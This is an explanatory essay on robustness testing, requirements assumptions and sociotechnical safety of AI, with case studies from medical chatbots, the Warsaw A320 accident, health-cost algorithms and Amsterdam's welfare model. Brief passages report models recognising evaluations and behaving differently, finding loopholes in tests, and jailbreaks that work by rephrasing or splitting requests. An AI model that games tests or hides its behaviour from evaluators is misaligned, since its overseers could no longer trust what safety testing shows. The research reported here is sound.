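# Technical robustness and social context in the safety of AI systems

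## Robustness, safety and social context: what the terms mean

Technical robustness is a trained AI model's ability to keep performing within stated bounds when its inputs are altered, unfamiliar or designed to make it fail. Engineers measure it by testing, mostly before anyone relies on the model for real work. Safety is broader and concerns whether people come to unacceptable harm once the technology is in use. Critics from safety engineering and the social sciences argue that robustness tests cannot establish safety, because harm depends on who uses a system, for what purpose, and in which organisation. Others reply that much technical work stays useful wherever a model is used.

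A medical chatbot can look very different from the technical and the social side. Large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, now score almost perfectly on medical licensing examinations. The people who write examination questions know medicine and include every decisive detail, but a person at home with a sudden, severe headache does not know which details are decisive. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to work through written medical scenarios with the help of chatbots from 2024. They read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In the most extreme case they found, two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek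 emergency care.

The examination scores were genuine. They describe how a model handles complete questions, and the person with the headache had not asked one.

### The terms

The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, here text into text. The *AI system* is the model together with the software, people, procedures and organisations through which it acts. The *setting* consists of the users, the workplace, the institutions and the physical surroundings where the system operates. The boundary between system and setting is not sharp, so somebody has to decide where to draw it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that the system include those conditions for an accident that the designers have some control over. By that rule, the wording of the chat window and the questions the chatbot asks back are part of the medical system, while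 the distance to the nearest hospital is part of the setting.

*Robustness* has a formal version, which may be one reason researchers like it so much. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for engineers who build products on machine learning, gives it as a condition on a model f:

for all inputs x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here d measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε is the largest distance that counts as a small change. The condition requires the model to give the same answer to inputs that are close together. No useful model can meet it for every input. One could turn a photograph of a stop sign into a photograph of a speed-limit sign through steps each smaller than ε, and the model would have to answer "stop" at every step. Engineers therefore check the neighbourhood of particular inputs, or take an average over many. They also have to choose d, which means deciding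 what the model should be robust against, such as fog, rain on the lens or a tilted post.

Requiring identical outputs is too strict for a chatbot, since two differently worded replies can give the same advice. If we compare the advice instead, the two headache messages look like a plain robustness failure, because a small change in the input led to a large change in the advice. The incomplete first messages are a different problem. If a user leaves out the symptom that separates a migraine from a haemorrhage, the same message fits both conditions, and even a model that is stable under rewording would have to ask about the symptom to tell them apart.

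*Reliability* is how consistently a component meets its specification, which is a statement of what the machine must do. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on accidents in software-controlled systems, defines it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. The conditions are part of the definition, so brakes have not failed if a driver uses them too late and hits the car in front.

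*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm when the whole system is in use. Authors differ over what counts as harm. In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson includes any undesired loss, even a delayed product launch. The textbook chapter limits harm to death and injury, damage to property, and harm to the environment or society, though it also includes the stress that a bad recommendation causes. Arguments about AI mostly use something close to the narrower definition.

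A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm if the surrounding conditions are bad. A person with a brain haemorrhage who has read that rest will help is in a hazardous state. Whether they die may depend on whether a flatmate happens to check on them. Designers cannot control that, but they can try to keep the system out of the hazardous state, so safety engineers work on hazards more than on accidents.

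### Reliability and safety

A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a tank that holds gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and may do more damage. The textbook chapter uses the same example and adds that a tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerous.

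A whole plant can also be reliable without being safe. A chemical plant may make its product on schedule for years while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Conversely, some human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not fit the circumstances, so they acted safely even though they were unreliable by the standard of their instructions. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

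That is a claim about logic, and it is easy to read too much into it. Where accidents mostly begin with a component's mistake, fewer mistakes will usually mean fewer accidents. The textbook chapter acknowledges this but still classes robustness as a matter of reliability. It advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable part and designing what surrounds it to allow for its mistakes. For example, a car might check whether it still reads a road sign the same way when the image is slightly blurred, and switch to a backup if it does not. This advice suits a car because one company designs most of what surrounds the model. A developer that offers a general chatbot to the public controls far less of what surrounds the model, so it has more reason to work on the model itself.

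Today that work consists mostly of testing. Engineers add noise, blur or typing errors to inputs the model already handles and count how often its answer changes. They also test it on unfamiliar data, such as scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training examples, to measure how much accuracy it loses under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. They write hostile prompts to try to make a chatbot break its own rules. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. In red-teaming, people or other AI models act as attackers and search freely for failures that are not on any fixed list.

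All of these assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which has become a less reliable assumption. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from a deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

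The wider view is usually called *sociotechnical*. It treats people, organisations and technology as one system whose results depend on how they interact. The term comes from research on coal mining. In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London were looking for ways to raise output in British industry without heavy investment. Coal was the country's chief source of power, but in the newly nationalised mines productivity lagged behind mechanisation, miners were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

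Eric Trist, one of the researchers, later wrote in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) that before mechanisation, small groups of miners had handled the whole cycle of getting coal and managed themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method operated on a larger scale, with many more men, each assigned one task, and supervisors to coordinate them. The tasks still had to fit together shift after shift, but the method had broken up the groups that used to coordinate them.

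Trist's colleague Ken Bamforth had been a miner. On a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, he found a new seam, the Haighmoor, where the men had brought back self-governing groups while using more machinery than their predecessors had. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research. It also objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the field's founding paper, Trist and Bamforth (1951), *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. The board argued that other miners would come to expect something it could not give them.

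Trist, Higgin and colleagues later reported figures from Durham in *Alternative Work Organizations*. They compared two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as a single group, rotated through the tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

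| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on extra tasks and delays | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The 78 percent figure is adjusted for the conventional face's poorer haulage; unadjusted, it is 67 percent. Much of the difference came from work that one group created for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. The men who loaded it were paid by the ton, and took little care to keep their roof supports from hindering the group that moved the equipment afterwards. Each group did what its pay rewarded, much as a component meets its specification, but the face as a whole fell behind in 69 percent of its cycles.

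Trist and colleagues compared one pair of coal faces and claimed only the direction of the effect, not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. The composite team had selected itself and was paid under a different system, so the comparison does not show how much self-selection, pay and work organisation each contributed. In 1981 Trist put the gain in output at 25 percent and called the faces similar in every respect except work organisation, which is more than the original analysis had claimed. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than that for the percentages, because the researchers could watch what one group left behind become the next group's work.

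Trist proposed regarding a workplace as people and equipment together, with results that depend on how well the two fit. He meant this to apply at the level of the work group, the whole organisation and society. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) traces the idea's use in the introduction of computer systems.

It reached AI in at least two ways, one of them through safety engineering. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its institutions. Dobbe applied her lessons to AI, which he describes as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers can correct the model's outputs for bias, but officers with discretion may keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become data for the next model.

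The other line of work was research on fairness. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces it from early work on bias in data mining to the public argument over risk scores in American pretrial detention, which the news organisation ProPublica had investigated. Researchers responded with mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which proved impossible to satisfy together. Critics complained that the preference for formalism had made the field insensitive to social context. "AI safety", in the sense of preventing advanced systems from escaping human control, developed in a separate community.

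The two communities have since begun to talk. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 where Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, discussed a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. They had shown that, under certain assumptions, a machine that optimises only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a machine that serves only some of the people it affects, and concluded that groups should not be left out of the design. Audience members pointed out that the proof treats the things people care about as independent of one another, which may not be true in real cases.

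### What "separate" can mean

The dispute over robustness testing is about whether technical work on a model can be separated from knowledge of the setting where the model is used, and how the people who build AI systems can get and use that knowledge.

The first question is harder to argue about than it looks, because "separate" has three meanings. First, work can be separate because different people do it. For example, one team measures how well a medical model performs when symptoms are misspelt, while another listens to how patients describe pain. Industries often divide labour this way, and it does no harm as long as the teams share what they learn.

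Technical work can also be done before anyone knows where a system will be used. A developer might train and test a general-purpose model in spring, and a hospital that no one had planned for might start using it in autumn. This is almost unavoidable for such models, since no one can study every eventual setting in advance.

In the third and much stronger meaning, a result is separate if it holds in every setting. Neither of the other two meanings implies this. For example, a supplier may test a car's brakes in its own laboratory, years before the car goes on sale, with staff who never meet a driver. The work is separate in people and in time. But the brakes have to meet a required stopping distance, which somebody worked out from the speeds people drive at and the gaps they leave. The same pass mark could be worthless on roads where those speeds and gaps are different.

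The same distinction applies to robustness results. A proof that a model's answer stays constant within distance ε of some input holds wherever the model is used. Whether ε and d cover the changes that will occur in a clinic depends on the clinic. Research agendas rarely need to mark the difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verification, "Assessing if the system works as specified", separately from specification and validation, which it describes as "Defining the system's purpose". Such a list is compatible with all three meanings and does not assume the third.

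The second question begins with whoever supplies the stopping distance. For a medical chatbot, one equivalent would be how often people leave something important out of their first message. Licensing examinations don't measure this. Bean and colleagues got a rough figure, 16 in 30, by giving chatbots to members of the public and reading what they typed.

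## What a robustness test shows and what it assumes

The stopping distance that a car's brakes have to meet rests on somebody's estimate of how people drive. In the 1990s two computer scientists, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, gave this kind of dependence a general form. They worked on requirements engineering, the part of software development concerned with what a system is for. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

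E, S ⊢ R

The *requirement*, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the machine is running. The *specification*, S, is what the machine must do, stated only in terms of events it can sense or cause. The *domain assumption*, E, which Jackson calls an "environment assertion", is a claim about the world that has to hold whatever the machine does. ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S without any other knowledge of the world.

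Jackson's main example is a lift whose car must stop level with the floor. The machine cannot detect the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The specification is to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. Whether the car then stops near the floor depends on how far it keeps rising. The domain assumption is that it rises another 8 inches after the motor cuts out, which leaves it a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn part let it rise 12 inches, the same correct program would leave passengers a step of nearly 4 inches.

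Software alone cannot meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift buttons do not identify who pressed them, so the customer needs different equipment. A chatbot similarly lacks necessary information when a user leaves out the decisive symptom, although it can ask the user for more details.

The formula also bears on how far technical work can be separated from its social context. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should isolate a program from the world it serves. *Engineering and Software Engineering* rejects this. Its example is radiotherapy, where developers have to know how staff position and restrain patients and whether they sometimes confuse one patient with another. The formula partly supports both views.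 Once S is fixed, a programmer can work on it without thinking about the world, but somebody has to get E right first, and work on the program can't show whether E is right.

E can also be true in one place and false in another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door lock that opens with a password. The requirement is to keep unauthorised people out, and the domain assumption is that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents forget and share their passwords, the lock works exactly as specified and still lets unauthorised people in.

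### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, could slow down using spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift), reversers (which direct the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic, so the aircraft kept the reversers locked until it was on the ground.

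No sensor measured "on the ground" as such. The official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), sets out what the aircraft measured in its place. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers accepted the same evidence or, as an alternative, wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, the formula comes out like this:

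- R: the crew can use reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the reversers unlock when, and only when, both shock absorbers are compressed.
- E: both shock absorbers are compressed when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

Before the landing, controllers warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind close to the ground. The pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, which Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. Controllers reported a moderate wind, partly from the right, so the pilots banked to the right against it. By then a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had shifted to behind them. The right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and nine seconds passed before the left leg registered a landing, with 1,275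 metres of runway left. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The nine seconds probably mattered a good deal. The commission measured an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft braking from 170 knots at first touch would have stopped in roughly 1,800 metres, and it had 2,030 metres ahead of it. This calculation is rough because brakes work less well while the wings still carry some of the aircraft's weight.

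O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, states that the inquiry found no errors in the control system, which had operated according to its specification. The commission's findings do not state this, but the times it recorded fit the logic it described. The devices unlocked when S required it, and E was false for nine seconds.

University courses often need a simpler version. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) gives one on a lecture slide, in which the machine enables reverse thrust when it detects turning wheels, on the assumption that wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. The assumption fails in heavy rain because wheels can aquaplane, or skate over standing water without turning properly. The commission thought that aquaplaning had probably begun with the first part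 of the roll. But in the actual aircraft, turning wheels could unlock only the spoilers, not the reversers, which depended on the load on the legs. The machine's model of the runway could therefore be wrong because of a fast landing on one leg as well as because of rain.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, not the braking logic. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the permitted 10. The cockpit display showed it, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also found that the crew's actions had been affected by the design, which they could not override, and by a manual that did not say how much extra runway the extra speed would need. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which would have helped at Warsaw but would also weaken the protection against reverse thrust in the air.

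### Robustness as a worst case

A robustness test of that braking logic might have added noise to the load sensors and checked that the decision stayed the same. The logic could have passed every time.

Ordinary training looks for a model that does well on average:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) from P of L(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. An input is x, and y is the right answer to it. P is the distribution that inputs and answers come from, in practice the training data. L is the loss, a score for how bad the model's output is. Robust training puts an opponent inside the formula:

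minimise over θ: average over (x, y) from P of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) describe an opponent who adds a change δ to each input, choosing from an allowed set Δ the change that most increases the model's loss. Training then looks for the model with the lowest average loss on these changed inputs. Δ often contains every change no larger than some limit ε.

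A hypothetical detector uses a single load reading, in tonnes, to classify whether an aircraft has landed. It outputs "landed" if the reading exceeds a threshold θ, its only adjustable number. The training data consist of two readings from the air, 0 and 1, and two from the ground, 6 and 9. The loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one.

| Largest sensor error allowed in Δ | Highest possible reading in the air | Lowest possible reading on the ground | Best threshold | Worst-case errors |
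|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tonnes | 1 | 6 | from 1 to just under 6 | none |
| 2 tonnes | 3 | 4 | from 3 to just under 4 | none |
| 3 tonnes | 4 | 3 | from 4 to just under 6 | 1 in 4 |

Ordinary training gives no reason to choose a threshold of 3.5 over one of 5.9. Robust training that allows for sensor errors of up to 2 tonnes does, and the resulting detector is provably correct whenever the true load is one of those in the data and the sensor is off by no more than 2 tonnes. If errors can reach 3 tonnes, no threshold is perfect, and the best one will sometimes miss a landing.

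Nothing in the calculation says whether the 2-tonne row or the 3-tonne row describes a real sensor. The method takes Δ as given and returns a correct result for either. Somebody has to know the sensor. And both rows leave out the Warsaw landing, where an aircraft was on the runway with next to no load on one leg. Its reading would have been the same as a reading from the air, so widening Δ to include it would force the detector to get one of the two wrong. As with the lift passenger, the information was missing from the input. (It did exist elsewhere on board: the flight recorder shows the radio altimeter within 2 feet of zero for the whole nine seconds.)

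The choice of loss is also an assumption about the world. The example counts a missed landing the same as a false one, but unlocking the reversers in mid-air would be far worse than unlocking them late. If false landings counted ten times as much, the best threshold could change in a harder case.

In large models the maximum inside the brackets is also hard to compute. A tester usually searches for damaging changes and reports the worst one found, so a better search might find a worse one. This happened often in the field's early years. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and fully or partly broke seven, while keeping to the defenders' own limits on δ. A mathematical proof that covers all of Δ avoids this problem, but according to the textbook chapter *Safety*, checking a single input this way often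 takes as much computation as running the model several thousand times.

### When the whole distribution changes

Sensor noise alters one input at a time. Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, and then each input may look perfectly ordinary. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. This is distribution shift, and there is a version of the worst-case formula for it:

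minimise over θ: max over Q in U of [ average over (x, y) from Q of L(θ, x, y) ]

Q is a distribution of data the model might be used on, and U is the set of all such distributions the designer wants to prepare for. The opponent now chooses a distribution from U instead of a change to one picture.

Suppose that model A misreads 1 percent of road signs in clear weather and 20 percent in snow, while model B misreads 3 percent and 6 percent. If snow makes up 5 percent of driving, A has the lower average error rate, at just under 2 percent compared with just over 3 for B. If U includes a driver who meets only snow, A's worst case is 20 percent and B's is 6, so the formula selects B. If U stops at 10 percent snow, the formula selects A. The two models have equal worst cases when U stops at 12.5 percent. The choice therefore depends on how much snow customers will meet, and that number has to come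 from a weather service or a sales department. U doesn't include fog, so the result doesn't show how well either model reads signs in it.

A developer can collect data from the places where the cars will go and build U from that data, and often should. But doing so is learning about the setting, and there are better ways to do that than guessing at a set and then testing.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

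For several years, the most popular choice of Δ was a set of changes to a picture too small for people to notice, rather than changes caused by weather or sensors. Researchers had found that such changes could make a model give a confident wrong answer. They called the altered inputs *adversarial examples* and produced a large literature on how to resist them, much of which they justified on security grounds.

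A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games whose threat models matched no specific security problem. Real attackers are rarely limited to making imperceptible changes to a given picture. A spammer can write any message that sells the product. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a model that resists tiny changes to pictures of the sign doesn't protect against that.

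One answer was that defence against attackers is only one reason to study small changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also lists learning how a model behaves in the worst case and measuring how far it still is from human perception, since people are not fooled by such changes. Ian Goodfellow was an author of both papers, so this was mostly researchers working out what their results meant rather than a dispute between rival groups. Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to state their threat model precisely, and so conceded much of the complaint.

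Other researchers tested models on changes that no attacker had chosen. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used images altered by fog, snow, blur and camera noise. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, collected shifts that had occurred in practice, such as tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data, and the training methods then available for handling such shifts did not close the gap.

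Language models then brought the real attackers that had been missing in 2018. People try to get chatbots to give forbidden answers, and they do not restrict themselves to imperceptible changes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such attacks have become harder, but that users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The threat model is now realistic, which makes the old complaint much weaker, but nobody can write down Δ. A distance ε between two pictures is easy to define and to prove things about. Developers worry about something closer to any text a determined person might type over an afternoon, and no one has a proof that covers that.

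### Tests of present models

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They say benchmarks often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out complications of real work, such as unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. It is less clear whether tests overstate or understate risk, but one worry is that they miss dangerous abilities. Models now more often find loopholes in evaluations and tell evaluations apart from real use.

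In the formula's terms, a model that can recognise a test may follow a different S during testing than in use. Being tested becomes part of the input, so every test result comes from a distribution that will never occur in use. Srivastava has proved that, in the worst case, if the inputs that trigger bad behaviour are so rare in testing that an evaluator can expect to see a few at most, no method that looks only at the model's outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use.

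Many safety benchmarks test too little for such limits to matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 (81 percent) tested only for well-understood risks, using fixed prompts or templates. Another 33 searched for new forms of known problems, for example by having a program alter prompts until one got past the model's safeguards. Only five tested for well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety testers tend to overlook, such as distribution shift, and two looked for unforeseen risks. Only 72 of the 210 listed the risks they left out.

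The count depends on how one sorts the benchmarks, and it probably understates the work on distribution shift, much of which is labelled as robustness rather than safety. A fixed test of a known risk is useful for comparing models and noticing when a new version has got worse, but its score is misleading if a reader takes it for a probability of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. In 166 benchmarks, the score was mainly or entirely the share of prompts a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

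They suggest a partial remedy, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8 percent of the test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate in the second category was about twice as high. After weighting, the first comes to about one failure in 90,000 queries and the second to one in 15,000, a sixfold difference. (Two other rows in the table, for violence and sexual content, do not follow from the formula. Their shares of real queries seem to have changed places.)

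The weighting brings the score closer to real use by adding two assumptions about the domain. One is that a product's users ask for the same things as the people in WildChat. Requests to a homework helper for schools and to a companion app for lonely adults will differ from WildChat's in opposite directions. The other assumption is that test prompts are about as hard to refuse as the real requests in their category. The score still doesn't account for severity, so a failure about self-harm counts the same as a rude joke. Deciding what a score should stand in for is a large problem of its own, and it begins well before testing, when someone chooses what a model should predict.

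### What a good result buys

A proof or a thorough test of robustness guarantees it wherever the assumptions hold. Jackson's lift program will work in any building where the sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor and the car coasts for 8 inches. A fitter can check these two distances with a ruler, so nobody has to test the program again in each building.

This saves the most work when the allowed set describes something a user of the model can measure. An airline that buys the invented landing detector can test the load sensor on a rig. If the sensor is never off by more than 2 tonnes, the proof about sensor errors applies to that airline's aircraft. Otherwise, the airline knows before the first flight that it needs a better sensor. A hospital can likewise check the noise in its scanners if the developer has stated how much noise the model tolerates.

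Tests on the rig do not show the airline how its pilots land in a storm. How the pilots landed at Warsaw depended on an outdated weather report, a manual that permitted extra speed, and the pairing of two captains, one of whom was checking the other's flying. The commission thought this unusual pairing had probably affected how they worked together.

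## How the choice of what to predict builds in social facts

In the formulas for robust training, y is the right answer to an input x. People readily agree on y when x is a photograph of a stop sign. But many models have to predict something that cannot be measured directly, such as how much medical care a person needs, so their developers substitute something measurable, called a *proxy*. Whatever the model learns to predict, proxy or not, is its *target variable*.

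### From an aim to a score

Suppose a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), developers measure creditworthiness by the probability of missing a loan payment. That choice involves a judgment about borrowers, because someone who misses a payment when her employer pays her late counts the same as someone who never meant to repay.

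Next the developers need data, but the bank has payment records only for people it lent to. If its staff used to turn down most applicants from one part of town, it has few records from there, and the developers have to decide whether those few borrowers resemble the other applicants from that area. They also choose the inputs, and so decide whether a postcode is acceptable evidence about a person.

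The trained model then gives each applicant a risk score, and somebody sets the score above which the bank refuses a loan. A low limit turns away many people who would have repaid, while a high one lets in more who will not. Statistics can give the number of mistakes of each kind at any limit, but deciding how many good customers the bank may refuse to avoid one bad loan requires a judgement about fairness and money.

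Finally, the developers test the model, usually against more records of missed payments. Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that a model can pass such a test by predicting the proxy accurately, even if it is wrong about what the proxy is meant to measure. Britain's welfare ministry, for example, wanted to find fraud, which depends on intent, but its proxy was any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes.

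Measurement theory recommends defining the concept first and then collecting data to fit it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly started from whatever data they had. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, usable elsewhere and cheap. If one target proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another, so a team may end up with a target that gives better scores but is further from its aim. After six months with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, concluded that a project's fairness often depends as much on how the team formulates the problem as on the resulting model.

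### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. Ideally the software would estimate how much each patient would benefit, but that is difficult, so health systems assume that the sickest benefit most. The developers of one widely used product used medical costs as a proxy for sickness. Their software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input.

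In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access, rare for outsiders, to the product's inputs, target and scores, and could compare them with medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

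At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

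The product, however, predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, the researchers point to earlier work on barriers such as transport, childcare and jobs, on mistrust of the health system, and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In Jackson's terms, the requirement was to help the sickest, the specification was to rank patients by expected cost, and the domain assumption, which social facts made false, was that equally sick patients cost the same.

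Greater robustness would not have helped. Suppose that two patients have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $1,801 less. The programme takes anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. If errors in the claims data can push a prediction up or down by as much as $2,000, all amounts being equally likely, the first patient gets in 75 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. Engineers then make the model more robust, so that the same errors move its prediction by $500 at most. Now the first patient always gets in and the second never does. Any test that takes cost as the right answer would record an improvement. (With the line at $7,500, the steadier model would admit both patients every time. Robustness makes a model follow its target more consistently, for better or worse.)

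Changing the target helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
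| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model that predicted illness selected nearly twice the share of Black patients as the model that predicted cost, though it was somewhat less accurate at predicting cost. Doctors' discretion had changed the share far less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test.

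*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a failure to perceive risk by developers who worried about bias but missed it in their own proxy. That is fair, but many others also treated cost as the thing to predict. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

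### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam started developing Smart Check, a model that would screen welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. That same year, a scandal broke over the Dutch child benefit system, in which officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm. Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar. It aimed to investigate fewer people and find more real errors among them.

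Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was trained on some 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. More than half of the training cases carried the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The developers used 15 inputs, leaving out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect.

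They also had to define fairness. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the second measure and against Dutch applicants by the third. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data so that applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less if investigators had found a problem and for more if they had not. The reverse applied to applicants with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the test data. Before the pilot, the city stated in its entry in the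 national algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picked out applications better than staff did.

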